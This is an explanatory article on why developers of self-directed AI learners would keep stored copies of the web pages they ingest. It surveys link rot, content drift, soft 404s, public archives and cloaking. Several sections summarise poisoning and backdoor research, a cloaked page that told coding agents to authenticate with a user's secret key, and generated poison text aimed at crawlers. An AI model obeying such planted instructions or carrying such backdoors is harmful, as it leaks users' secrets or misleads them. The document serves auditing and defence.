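# Keeping copies of web pages at the moment a self-directed AI learner reads them

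## What is a learner that crawls the web for itself, and what would a record of its reading contain?

An autonomously crawling learner is an AI system that chooses web pages for itself and learns from them, with little human review of each page. It can train on a page's text, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. It can also store the text, or facts drawn from it, in a lasting memory that it consults later. Ingestion is the moment when a page's content enters the training data or that memory.

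The simplest record of such a learner's reading is a list of the addresses it visited. The list takes almost no storage, but whoever controls an address can change what it returns. If the learner later asserts something false or behaves oddly, its developers will want the text it learned from, and an address may no longer lead them to it. They could find that text in a snapshot, which is a stored copy of the bytes the learner received for a page, with the time and the request that produced them. A snapshot shows what the learner received, but not whether the page was true or honest.

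### From an address to a lasting change

The learner's loop starts when it chooses a URL, the address of a page or file on the web. A URL contains a domain name, which identifies the site and ends in something like .org or .com, and a path, which identifies one item on that site. The learner may find the URL in search results or on a page it has just read. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names, grants only short leases on domain names. When a holder stops paying, anyone may take over the name.

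Next the learner sends the site's server an HTTP request, a short message for fetching the item at that path. The request includes headers, which are lines of extra information such as the name of the requesting software, the preferred language and any cookies from earlier visits. The server returns an HTTP response, which contains a status code (200 for success, 404 for a missing page), its own headers, and a body with the bytes of the page, usually in HTML, the markup language of the web. The server's operator can make the response depend on anything in the request, so two visitors who use the same URL in the same second can receive different bodies.

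Raw HTML is full of menus and layout code, so software extracts the readable text, and filters then discard pages that look like junk. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much these steps remove, using pages from Common Crawl, a public copy of a large part of the web. They replaced real reader comments in the stored pages with their own text and ran the result through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open corpus for training language models. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters keep or discard whole pages, and 28.8% of the pages passed the rule-based checks, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of what was left passed the quality filter. Overall, about 4% of the planted comments would have reached the training set. Graf and colleagues also found that the main content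 of automated advertisements did not appear in the extracted text, although a human visitor would see it.

The text that a learner ingests can differ a good deal from both the page in a visitor's browser and the bytes in the server's response. In the last step of the loop, after extraction and filtering, the system trains on the text or writes it to memory.

### How much real systems have chosen for themselves

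The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), from Carnegie Mellon University, is an early system of this kind. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the goal as a program that runs around the clock, extracts facts from the web and uses them to get better at extraction. The researchers gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which company makes which product, with 10 to 15 examples of each. In 67 days it added 242,453 beliefs to its knowledge base.

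Two of NELL's components read web pages, but only one chose which pages to read. The first looked for telling phrases, such as "mayor of X", in a fixed collection of 500 million English web pages that researchers had already gathered, so anyone with the same collection can check its work. The other, CSEAL, searched the live internet. It built queries from beliefs that NELL already held, fetched 50 pages per query, and mined them for lists and tables. With five queries per category and ten per relation, it could fetch up to 58,250 pages in one pass. NELL completed 66 passes, so CSEAL may have made about 3.8 million fetches that no researcher picked. People supervised NELL only by spending a few minutes approving inference rules after every tenth pass.

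One published example of NELL's beliefs is that Dublin Airport is a city in Ireland. This error came from the fixed collection, so a researcher could still search the same pages for the sentences that caused it. The correct belief that the buff-throated warbler is a bird came from CSEAL alone, and its evidence was on live pages that may have changed since.

NELL was often wrong. Carlson and colleagues had human judges check 100 beliefs from each third of the run, and the share that were correct fell from 90% to 71% to 57%. They name accumulating errors as a known weakness of this kind of learning, and a wrong belief could affect what the program read later through CSEAL's queries. CSEAL also required fairly little evidence for a new belief. Its confidence in a candidate was 1 − 0.5<sup>c</sup>, where c is the number of list and table patterns that yielded the candidate. Any candidate above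 0.9 became a belief if it passed the consistency checks, so four patterns were enough (0.9375). The program never withdrew a belief once it had accepted it.

Carlson and colleagues designed NELL to keep a justification for each belief, and each component supplied a summary of its evidence. The summaries held more than a list of URLs, but they did not preserve the pages. NELL also did not represent when a fact was true, so the judges had to count a sports team's former coach as correct. A later version had about 120 million beliefs and was allowed to send Google 100,000 search queries a day, so people could not feasibly review its reading page by page.

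An ordinary language model, by contrast, picks none of its reading. Common Crawl's software collects the pages, and the model's developers filter them and run the training. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on live web search choose far more of what they read. In reinforcement learning, developers reward good outcomes and adjust the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent writes its own queries and decides which results to open, but the reward for its final answer typically drives the change in its weights. A page can therefore influence the weights without being a training text in the usual sense, and a record for such an agent has to link each page to the attempt in which the agent opened it.

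### Distributed datasets, dumps and the two times

Publishers of training data face the same gap between an address and its content. Many release what Carlini and colleagues call distributed datasets, which list URLs with a label or caption for each, and every user has to download the content separately. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion image URLs with captions, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Publishers leave the content out to avoid the cost of storage and for privacy and copyright reasons.

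A dump is a bulk copy of a site that the site's operator publishes at intervals, as Wikipedia does. Everyone who downloads the same dump gets the same text. Common Crawl also publishes the pages themselves, but it copies them from other people's sites.

Let *u* be a URL and *x* the content it returns. A dataset's maintainer first collects *x* at time *t*, and a user downloads from *u* at a later time *t'*. An ordinary index entry doesn't show whether the content at *t'* is the same as the content at *t*. Carlini and colleagues describe two attacks that depend on timing, one against distributed datasets and one against dumps. For a learner that crawls for itself, *t* is when it fetches the page, and *t'* is when somebody returns to *u* to find out what it read. The learner's position is also worse because no maintainer looked at the page beforehand.

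### How little poison is enough

Data poisoning means placing content in training data to change what a model learns. One form is the backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so they tend to miss the backdoor.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each size got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean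 data. To separate the effects of model size and dataset size, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To test whether this had worked, they measured the perplexity of the model's output, or how improbable the text was, on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

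The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, the attack would have needed 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues found that success also depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned finished models, even as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

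The paper reports several limits to this result. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and measure, and the 72 models did not go through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switches the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Later work suggests that the earlier study's figure of 250 documents should not be read as a universal threshold. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a harder behavior, in which an agent with access to a user's command line downloads and runs an attacker's script when it sees a trigger. Their lowest dose was 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens, which is slightly more poison by volume than the earlier study's 250 documents. After clean follow-up training, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued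 the command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each, though that figure comes from a single training run. When the poison made up 0.1% of the corpus and the trigger was one that occurs naturally in file paths, the rate was 92.7%.

The evidence on model size also conflicts. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues tried to bias models towards one company over another, and found that larger models kept less of the bias after follow-up training. Models kept under 15% of it at 709 million parameters and about 40% at 65 million.

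An attacker must also get the poisoned documents into the corpus. Anthropic, several of whose researchers worked on the 2025 study, argues that this has always been the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee that one page got in could make that page longer. Graf and colleagues found a comment system on 3.4% of crawled pages. After losses in extraction and filtering, a comment aimed at a random page had a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus. Getting 250 poisoned documents in would therefore take roughly 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. That estimate is for a general web crawl. An attacker who can guess what a self-directed learner will search for might need far fewer attempts, though none of these experiments tests that.

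Spot checks are nearly useless against amounts this small. A reviewer who read a random million tokens of the largest model's training data would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing any of the 250 documents. A developer is more likely to notice a strange behaviour first and then trace it to the pages that caused it, which is possible only if a record exists.

### The questions for the record

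For each page that a learner ingests, a useful record would answer five questions:

- Which bytes arrived? This means the body exactly as the server sent it, with the status code and headers.
- When did they arrive, and when did the learner ingest them, if that was later?
- What request produced them? The URL alone is too little here, because the response may depend on the headers and on where the request came from. For a system like CSEAL the search query belongs here too.
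- What text did the software extract from them, and which versions of the extractor and filters did the work?
- Which training step or memory entry used that text?

WARC, the standard file format for storing web requests and responses, can hold the bytes of each page, the request that fetched it and the time. The developer's own logs have to show which training step used each page.

Those logs need to cover the data around a suspect page as well as the page itself. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt mentioned the name Michael. The model never did so when trained on those examples alone, but it began to when clean examples were added to the same 5,000. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and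 fell to zero when all of it was. This is one unusual backdoor in one kind of training, and the result fits poorly with the finding that the number of poisoned documents is nearly all that matters. Still, a developer who took the suspect pages from storage and trained a test model on them alone could wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

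## Why does a URL not show what a page said when it was read?

A URL identifies a place on the web rather than a particular text. The owner can edit the page, delete it, or redirect visitors to another address, and someone else can register the domain name if it lapses. None of these changes alters the URL. A few URLs identify a fixed version, such as the link to an old revision of a Wikipedia article, but they depend on the site's operator to keep that version unchanged.

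Most changes to what a URL shows are innocent. In 2008 a New York Times article about a congressional race linked to the web page of a New York City Council member. Years later the link still worked, but it led to the page of the member who held the seat by then. *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web* (Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton, 2021) gives this example and also describes a deliberate change. A prankster bought a domain that Supreme Court Justice Alito had linked to in a published opinion, and replaced the material with a comment on how short-lived links are.

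Researchers call it link rot when a URL no longer returns the page, and content drift when the URL still works but returns different content. Drift is worse for an investigator, who may mistake the new text for the evidence. Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Scholarly Context Adrift* that nobody can misread an error message, whereas a reader who reaches a changed page has no way to tell that it changed. After an error, the investigator at least knows to look for the evidence elsewhere.

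### How many pages disappear

*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), from the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, is the best-known measurement of how many web pages disappear. The researchers sampled about a million pages that Common Crawl had archived from 2013 to 2023, roughly 91,000 for each year, and requested their addresses again in October and early November 2023. A quarter of all the pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013. Most of the missing pages, 16% of the sample, had disappeared from sites that still worked, and the other 9% had gone along with the whole domain.

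About one in five pages from 2021 were gone two years later, and 8% of pages from 2023 were gone after a few months. Social media posts can disappear even faster. The same researchers followed nearly five million tweets in the spring of 2023, and 18% were no longer public by mid-June. Half of the tweets that disappeared did so within six days.

The Pew study measured whether pages had disappeared, not whether their text had changed. Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as gone only if its domain was no longer in the Domain Name System or the server returned one of nine status codes, such as 404. A page that had lost all its original text still counted as accessible if its address worked, so the other three quarters of the pages may no longer read as they did when Common Crawl copied them.

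More recent figures also show steady losses. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) compares 15 crawls of German university sites between 2013 and 2021 and estimates that about 27% of the URLs turned over each year. Some of those addresses may still work, since a crawler also misses a page when other pages stop linking to it. For *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), researchers tried to download images from 371.8 million URLs in DataComp, a distributed dataset, and succeeded for 76.1% of them.

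### Error pages that report success

Status codes don't identify every missing page. Many servers answer a request for a missing page with status 200 and send an error message or the site's home page as the body. Engineers call this a soft 404. Software that checks only the status code will count the page as accessible, and the Pew researchers counted soft 404s as accessible for the same reason.

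Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, tested how common this is by requesting nonexistent pages from about 1,500 sites, using paths of 16 random characters. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned status 200. An AI model that labelled 172 of these responses from their contents mistook 28 for ordinary content, because a home page or a list of products looks normal at any address.

Zhang also fetched 7,293 real pages with a simple program that does not run scripts. Automatic labeling marked 20.9% of the responses with status 200 as lacking the page's main content. These included error pages, checks meant to stop bots, and empty frames that a browser would have filled in by running JavaScript. The true share may be somewhat lower, because when a second AI model reviewed 300 responses from one part of the data, the estimate for that part fell from 25.5% to 20.0%. All the requests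 came from one location, and other visitors might be blocked more or less often.

This affects the learner's own visit as well as any later check. A log could hold the URL, the date and even the status code 200 for a page the learner never saw. The learner might instead have ingested a prompt to prove that it was human.

### How many pages change

Measuring drift requires a record of what the page used to contain, which Jones and colleagues got from web archives. They started with about a million links in scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012, and searched 19 archives for two copies of each linked page, the last one archived before the article's publication and the first one archived after it. If the two copies scored perfectly on all four measures of text similarity, the researchers assumed that the article's author had seen the same text. In August 2015 they opened the links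 that had passed this test. More than a fifth returned no content. Of the 241,091 others that they could compare with the archived copy, 76% had changed.

That figure depends on a very strict standard. A page counted as unchanged only if it scored perfectly on all four measures, so a small edit could be enough to make it count as changed. However, the choice of pages probably pushed the figure down, because a page was included only if its text had stayed the same between two archived copies, which favours pages that seldom change.

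Jones and colleagues also tried a looser standard, an average score above 80 out of 100. About 60% to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 still met it three years later. But the score is a poor measure of meaning. Their example sentences "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" average 91.8, which would pass. On a long page, a false number or an added "not" would lower the score far less.

Zittrain and colleagues used human judgment instead. The New York Times gave them the roughly 2.3 million links to outside sites in its articles from 1996 to mid-2019. A script tested the links that led to a specific page and found that 25% were dead, ranging from 6% of links from 2018 to 72% of links from 1998. People then opened a random 4,500 of the links that the script had counted as working, read the articles they came from, and judged that 13% of the pages no longer held what the article had pointed to.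 The share was 4% for links published in 2019 and about 25% for those from 2009.

Only about 1% of the drifted links led to domains that had changed hands. The rest led to pages that had been updated in ordinary ways, like the council member's. But the reviewers had no copies of the original pages, so they could not have noticed an edit that changed a fact without changing the page's subject.

Zhang also made the newest measurement, using ExpertQA, a dataset of AI-written answers in which experts checked whether the cited web pages supported each claim. The dataset includes the passages that the pages contained in 2023. In October 2026 Zhang fetched the pages again and had an AI model judge whether they still supported the claims. Among pages that still had usable content, 5.8% no longer supported them. If Zhang had accepted every response with status 200 as the page, the figure would have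 been 21.9%, and most of the increase would have come from error pages, bot checks and half-loaded pages. A careless count of drift can therefore include a good deal of hidden link rot.

The figures range from 5.8% to 76% mainly because the researchers measured different things. Zhang checked whether a page still supported one claim, Zittrain and colleagues checked whether it still held the relevant information, and Jones and colleagues checked whether the text was the same. The last test, the strictest, is the closest fit for an investigator who wants to know what a learner ingested, because the learner trained on the exact wording. A planted trigger may be only a few words in an otherwise unchanged page.

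Reputable owners do not always announce changes. According to The Journalist's Resource, Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, compared more than 200 public datasets on US government sites with archived versions and found that nearly half had been altered, in most cases by replacing "gender" with "sex". Only 15 of the altered datasets carried a note about the change. Euronews (2025) reports that it is unclear whether anyone changed the numbers as well as the labels. An investigator could not determine this from the current files alone.

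### Changed images in LAION-400M

The largest count of changed content is for images. LAION-400M, a dataset released in 2021, lists about 408 million image URLs with captions. Carlini and colleagues downloaded the images in April and August 2022 and compared them with the images at the time of release. About 175 million entries (43%) had changed by April, and 183 million (45%) by August.

Carlini and colleagues could not compare the files directly, because nobody had saved the original bytes. Instead, they used the original embeddings from CLIP, a model that turns an image into a long list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, *a* and *b*, is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the lists, as vectors, point in the same direction. They counted an image as changed if the similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99,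 which means an angle of more than about 8 degrees.

A value below 0.99 shows that CLIP detected a difference between the two images, but not what the difference was. The owner may have replaced the photograph, cropped it, or saved it at a lower quality. The timing suggests that many of the changes were minor edits or came from differences in how the images were processed. If owners had been replacing pictures at a steady rate, the count should have kept climbing steadily, but it rose by only 8 million between April and August.

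A CLIP similarity above 0.99 does not prove that the file is unchanged. A changed digit in a chart might barely affect the embedding, and an attacker could design a new image to match the old one's embedding. Carlini and colleagues looked at a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing that appeared malicious. For an older dataset, Conceptual Captions, they had the original images, so they could also check whether the bytes were identical.

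### What an auditor can learn from a URL and a date

Suppose a learner tells its users that a visa costs 40 euros, when the embassy charges 60. Its log has one relevant line, which gives the address of the embassy's fees page and the date 6 October 2025. An auditor opens the address a year later. The page loads normally and gives the fee as 60 euros.

The auditor knows what the address returns today and that the learner's software recorded a visit to it on that date. The log is consistent with several explanations for the error. The embassy may have raised the fee during the year, after the learner read a page that was correct at the time. The learner may have misread the page or taken the figure from somewhere else. It may have received an error page with status 200, or a version that the server shows only to some visitors. Someone may also have broken into the site and changed the fee for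 a week.

If the page had given the fee as 40 euros, the auditor would have a likely source for the error but no proof, since somebody could have edited the page after the learner's visit. A long passage that matched the learner's output word for word would be stronger evidence, unless both came from a third page. If the address had returned a 404 error, the auditor would know only that the page is missing now, not when it disappeared or what it contained.

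The page may include the date its owner last updated it, and the server may send a date in a Last-Modified header. Both come from the party whose conduct the auditor is checking. Server headers are also sometimes wrong by accident. Jones and colleagues examined about 120,000 pairs of archived copies that were identical according to their headers, and in 1.1% of the pairs the text did not fully match.

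The published rates of rot and drift are more useful for a whole log than for a single page. If a learner read a million pages, and they aged like the newest links in the New York Times study, with 6% dead and 4% of the working ones drifted, about 60,000 addresses would be dead. A script could find most of them in a few days. About 37,600 more would work but show something else. To find those, the auditor would have to compare all 940,000 working pages with earlier copies, which the log doesn't contain.

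Those averages come from pages whose owners mostly had no reason to hide anything. Someone who plants a false sentence for a learner to read has a reason to remove it afterwards, and can restore the original page in a few seconds. An auditor who then follows the link will find nothing wrong on the page.

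## Can a second visit or a public archive show what the learner received?

A second visit to a page may not show what the learner received, even if an auditor makes it before anyone has had time to edit the page. A copy in a public archive may not show it either. A server's response can depend on who sends the request as well as when it arrives, and the auditor and the archive are both different visitors from the learner.

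### Ordinary reasons for different responses

If the learner and an auditor request the same URL in the same second, they may still end up with different content. The server may look up the location of each network address and send one visitor prices in euros and the other prices in dollars. It may send a whole newspaper article to a visitor whose cookie shows a paid subscription, and only the first paragraph to anyone else. Many companies also test changes by randomly assigning each visitor to the old or new version of a page. A program that doesn't run scripts may end up with less text than a browser, even if both received the same first response.

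*Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compares crawler setups on 2,000 websites and finds that a crawler's browser, automation software and behaviour all affect how sites treat it. An AI agent's click on a cookie banner can also change which scripts a page loads.

The visitor's declared identity matters more than it used to. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which routes over 16% of global internet traffic, began to block AI crawlers by default. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers such as Google's between then and January 2026. Sites that block AI crawlers still show their articles to people, so an auditor who opens a page in a browser could wrongly assume that the learner had read it.

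A learner may also read through an AI search service instead of fetching pages itself. Such services process the pages they fetch and reuse the result across accounts, and *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) points out that neither the user nor the publisher can see what the processing changed. The publisher's server log might not help either, because if the service had fetched the page earlier for somebody else, the log would contain no request from when the learner read it.

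### Cloaking aimed at AI agents

Cloaking means deliberately serving different content to different visitors, such as crawlers and people. Spammers have long used it to show search engines a page that ranks well, and phishing sites use it to show security scanners a harmless one.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how a site could aim cloaking at AI agents. The simplest method is to read the User-Agent header, in which the visitor's software gives its name. A server can also check whether the network address belongs to a data centre or a home, and whether the visitor runs scripts. A script can collect browser traits such as screen size, fonts and plug-ins, which together form a fingerprint. Agents are easy to recognise by these means because many run on automation tools that set a telltale property in the browser, some fill in forms instantly, and OpenAI publishes details that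 identify its agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) has since released software for fingerprinting web agents.

Zychlinski tried the attack on a small internal website. People who opened it saw ordinary technical documentation. When a script on the server detected an AI agent, the server sent a different page, with instructions to authenticate using a secret key from the user's computer. The attack worked on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, whether the assistant ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

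This demonstration doesn't measure how reliably the cloaking works. Zychlinski built the site and the script, gives no number of trials, and ran all three models in the same editor, so the script may have had only one kind of agent to recognise. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may refuse such a request more often. But the cloaking doesn't depend on the model, because the server picks the page before any model reads it. A learner could be misled just by ingesting the page, without obeying any instruction. Zychlinski notes that false information from a cloaked page could end up in an agent's memory. Nobody seems to know how common this kind of cloaking is, and Zychlinski suggests large-scale crawls to find out.

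In Zychlinski's design, the server sends the altered page only to visitors it confidently identifies as AI agents. People, well-known crawlers such as Google's, and visitors it can't classify all get the harmless page. An auditor with a browser would therefore get the harmless page, and an archive's crawler probably would too.

### Text that exists for one request

Some website operators feed false pages to AI crawlers as a protest. One service, Poison Fountain, generates flawed text and code for this purpose. An operator sets up a web server to recognise crawler requests and forward them to the service, which generates something new each time. A crawler can therefore receive this output at the address of an otherwise ordinary site.

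Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and 98.0% of them were unique. An auditor who repeated the learner's request would almost certainly get a different text, and the site's operator could not supply the original unless the server had kept a copy. The general style of the output may also change, since the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect without any action by the operators who used the service.

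The output looks like normal documentation and source code, but most of it contains errors. Three members of the research team read 322 of the responses and looked for false statements, broken logic, and code that called functions wrongly or called ones that don't exist. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One text is a fluent news report about a baseball team that doesn't exist. So far, software does this kind of checking poorly. When the researchers gave six language models the same instructions, their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

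Filters did little to remove the poisoned code. Zhang and colleagues ran it through a reproduction of the public filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, an open model for programming, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real, unfiltered source code from GitHub. Of the Poison Fountain documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, because the pipeline checks the form of code and not whether it works. StarCoder2's developers took their code from repositories rather than web pages, so the result applies to poisoned code that somebody has uploaded to a repository.

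Three filtering pipelines passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the text. Most removals came from one rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. That rule removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. The researchers did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect on a model's behaviour is unknown. But a developer can't assume that the filters discarded it, and can't recover it by requesting it again.

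### What Common Crawl caught

A crawler tarpit is a set of generated pages that link to more generated pages, built to waste a crawler's time. Zhang and colleagues set up a tarpit called Iocaine on their own machine, next to an ordinary site with similar pages, and sent a crawler through both. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the tarpit, it reached the researchers' limit of 1,500 requests with 5,053 addresses still unvisited. A self-directed learner without such a limit could read generated text for as long as it kept following links.

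The researchers searched Common Crawl for eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed, to see whether this material reaches public collections. The monthly crawls from January to June 2026 contained output from three of the addresses, totaling 564 distinct documents in 704 captures. Of these documents, 495 came from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit, and 14 from Poison Fountain. Another 4,353 documents came from two sites that Iocaine's developer runs and that no Reddit post in the study had disclosed.

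Common Crawl had no generated text from the other five addresses. One site blocks AI crawlers, and another uses scripts to load its content, so Common Crawl stored the page without that content. A third returned only "too many requests" messages, and a fourth returned ordinary blog pages. Common Crawl had no record of the fifth, an independent installation of Poison Fountain. A learner that runs scripts, or that uses a different name from Common Crawl's crawler, might have received generated text from some of these sites.

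One Nepenthes page from early 2025 also reached FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues searched two of the crawls behind FineWeb, which account for more than 443 million of its documents. Those crawls captured 36 pages of the maze, and only this one passed FineWeb's filters. It was computer-generated nonsense, but the language filter accepted it as English with a confidence of 0.985.

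The FineWeb document and Common Crawl's copy have the same timestamp to the second, so they come from the same fetch. The public archive shows exactly what arrived in this case because the FineWeb document came from that archive. A learner that fetches its own pages makes a separate request, and Common Crawl has no copy of that response.

### Why a public archive may not have the page

The best-known public archive is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library. It has catalogued more than a trillion pages, according to SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine*, so a developer could reasonably ask why a learner should keep its own copies.

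A public archive may not have copied the page at the time the learner read it. In the visa fee example, the archive might have copied the embassy's page in September and again in November, with the fee at 60 euros both times. That would make a lasting change unlikely, but someone could still have altered the page for a week in October, when the learner visited. The archive's crawler also has its own name and network addresses, so a cloaking server can recognize it and send it the harmless page.

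A public archive often has no copy of the page. The Internet Archive estimates that its Wayback Machine has preserved about 15% of the vanished pages in the Pew study. That estimate covers only one archive. The Pew researchers drew their sample from Common Crawl, which had therefore once copied every page in it.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests how AI agents cope with changing web designs. Ishmam and Marino considered using the Wayback Machine to supply older pages but decided against it. The archive holds a limited set of recorded pages, so an agent that follows a link to any other page gets an error. It also limits how fast a visitor can request pages, which would hinder an auditor with a million addresses to check. Ishmam and Marino could not find individual Wikipedia articles in the site's 2001 design, so they inferred an article's appearance from the main page.

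Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested whether AI agents could predict events using only what was public before 1 July 2026. Their archive contained about 20.1 million captures of news pages, but it missed many sites, so they added live web search. Because a live page may have changed since that date, an AI model checked each one before the agent saw it. In the runs that used only live search, the model withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages because they contained later information or their timing was unclear. Wikipedia was easier to handle because it stores every revision with its date, so the researchers could use each article's last revision before July.

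### Archives move, and publishers refuse them

Even an archived page may be hard to find later. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2021), in *Where Did the Web Archive Go?*, followed 16,627 archived pages in 17 public archives from November 2017 to January 2019, loading each page 39 times. Four archives changed their addresses during the study or soon after, without leaving redirects that software could follow, so the researchers had to search for the new locations by hand.

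These four archives held 1,981 of the pages. For 537 of them (27%), Aturban and colleagues could not find an exact match at the new location. In 517 cases they found a copy with a different capture time, status code or original address, and in 20 cases they found nothing. Their standard was strict enough that one BBC page counted as missing because the new copy, which looked identical, was captured ten minutes later. But when they requested a February 2006 copy of a US health agency's home page, the new archive sent them to one from October 2006 with different content. An auditor who didn't check the date could mistake the October text for the February text.

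One of the four was the National Library of Ireland's archive, which an organisation called the European Archive had hosted. By August 2018 an apparent spam site had taken over the European Archive's old domain name. An archive's address can lapse or change hands like any other URL. Another of the four was Perma.cc, which Harvard's law library runs to provide permanent links for academic citations. Of its 182 pages in the study, 18 could not be found after the change. The Canadian government's archive went offline in April 2020 and was still offline when Aturban and colleagues wrote their paper.

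Some websites, including news sites, have begun to block public archives. Reddit announced in 2025 that it would block the Internet Archive, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The New York Times followed late that year with what the Wayback Machine's director called a "hard block", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news websites and found that 241 disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. Site operators use these files to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone.

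Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) reports that by May, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Archive's access. The January count covered nine countries and the May count only local US sites, so the difference is not a growth rate, but Nieman Lab reports that the number has kept rising. Some restrictions also affect copies the Archive already has. The Guardian lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026).

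The publishers' stated reason is that AI companies could take their articles from the archive for training. None of them has confirmed to Nieman Lab that this has happened. The loss of news pages matters a great deal to an auditor, because a learner looking for current facts is likely to read the news, and newspapers sometimes revise articles without saying so. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that archived pages are often the only reliable record of how a story first appeared.

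### Comparing copies from several places

An outside copy is more useful when the learner has kept its own, because the auditor can then compare the two. The comparison works best if the copies are made close together, so when the learner fetches a page, a second program could request the same URL within a minute or so, from a home network and with an ordinary browser. If the learner's copy contains a paragraph that the other lacks, the site may be cloaking. Zychlinski mentions PhishParrot, a similar tool for phishing sites, which uses a language model to vary the crawler's network address and browser details until the crawler resembles the site's intended victims.

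Legitimate pages also differ between visitors because of location, login and testing. One way to allow for this is to fetch the page twice as the same visitor. If those two copies differ as much as copies fetched as two different visitors, the page varies from one fetch to the next, as it would with rotating advertisements. If the two copies match but a different visitor gets other text, the server is probably treating the visitors differently, though the reason may be harmless, such as translation. With Poison Fountain, however, two fetches as the same crawler would return unrelated texts, while a person's browser would show the site's normal page both times.

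Checking every page this way would at least double the number of requests, but a sample may be enough. Suppose a learner reads a million pages and 250 of them, on separate sites, show AI crawlers something false. If the developer fetches a random 1% of the pages again, or 10,000 pages, the chance of including at least one of the 250 is 1 − 0.99<sup>250</sup>, or about 92%. To detect the false content, the second visitor must also get the accurate version, and the software must distinguish a planted sentence from thousands of innocent differences, which is probably the harder part. Finding one of these pages would leave the other 249 undetected, but it would give the developer a reason to look for them.

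Zychlinski also recommends that agents vary their own fingerprints, so that a server can't easily single them out. This would make cloaking harder, but it would also get around publishers who refuse AI crawlers. A learner that did this would need to record which identity it used for each fetch, because otherwise nobody could later work out which version of a page the publisher meant it to see.

Archived copies can't provide this immediate comparison, but they can support the developer's record. If the Wayback Machine captured a page on the same day as the learner and the texts match, an outsider has some reason to believe that the developer hasn't altered the stored copy. If the texts differ, the archived page alone can't show whether the site changed between the two visits, the server cloaked the page, or somebody tampered with the developer's copy.

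## How does split-view poisoning exploit the time between checking a page and downloading it?

Split-view poisoning means changing what a URL returns after a dataset's maintainer has checked or indexed it and before developers download it for training. An attacker who gains control of the URL in that interval can serve developers content that the maintainer never saw, without changing the index. Carlini and colleagues, who named the attack, studied it in image datasets, where an attacker could carry it out by buying expired domain names.

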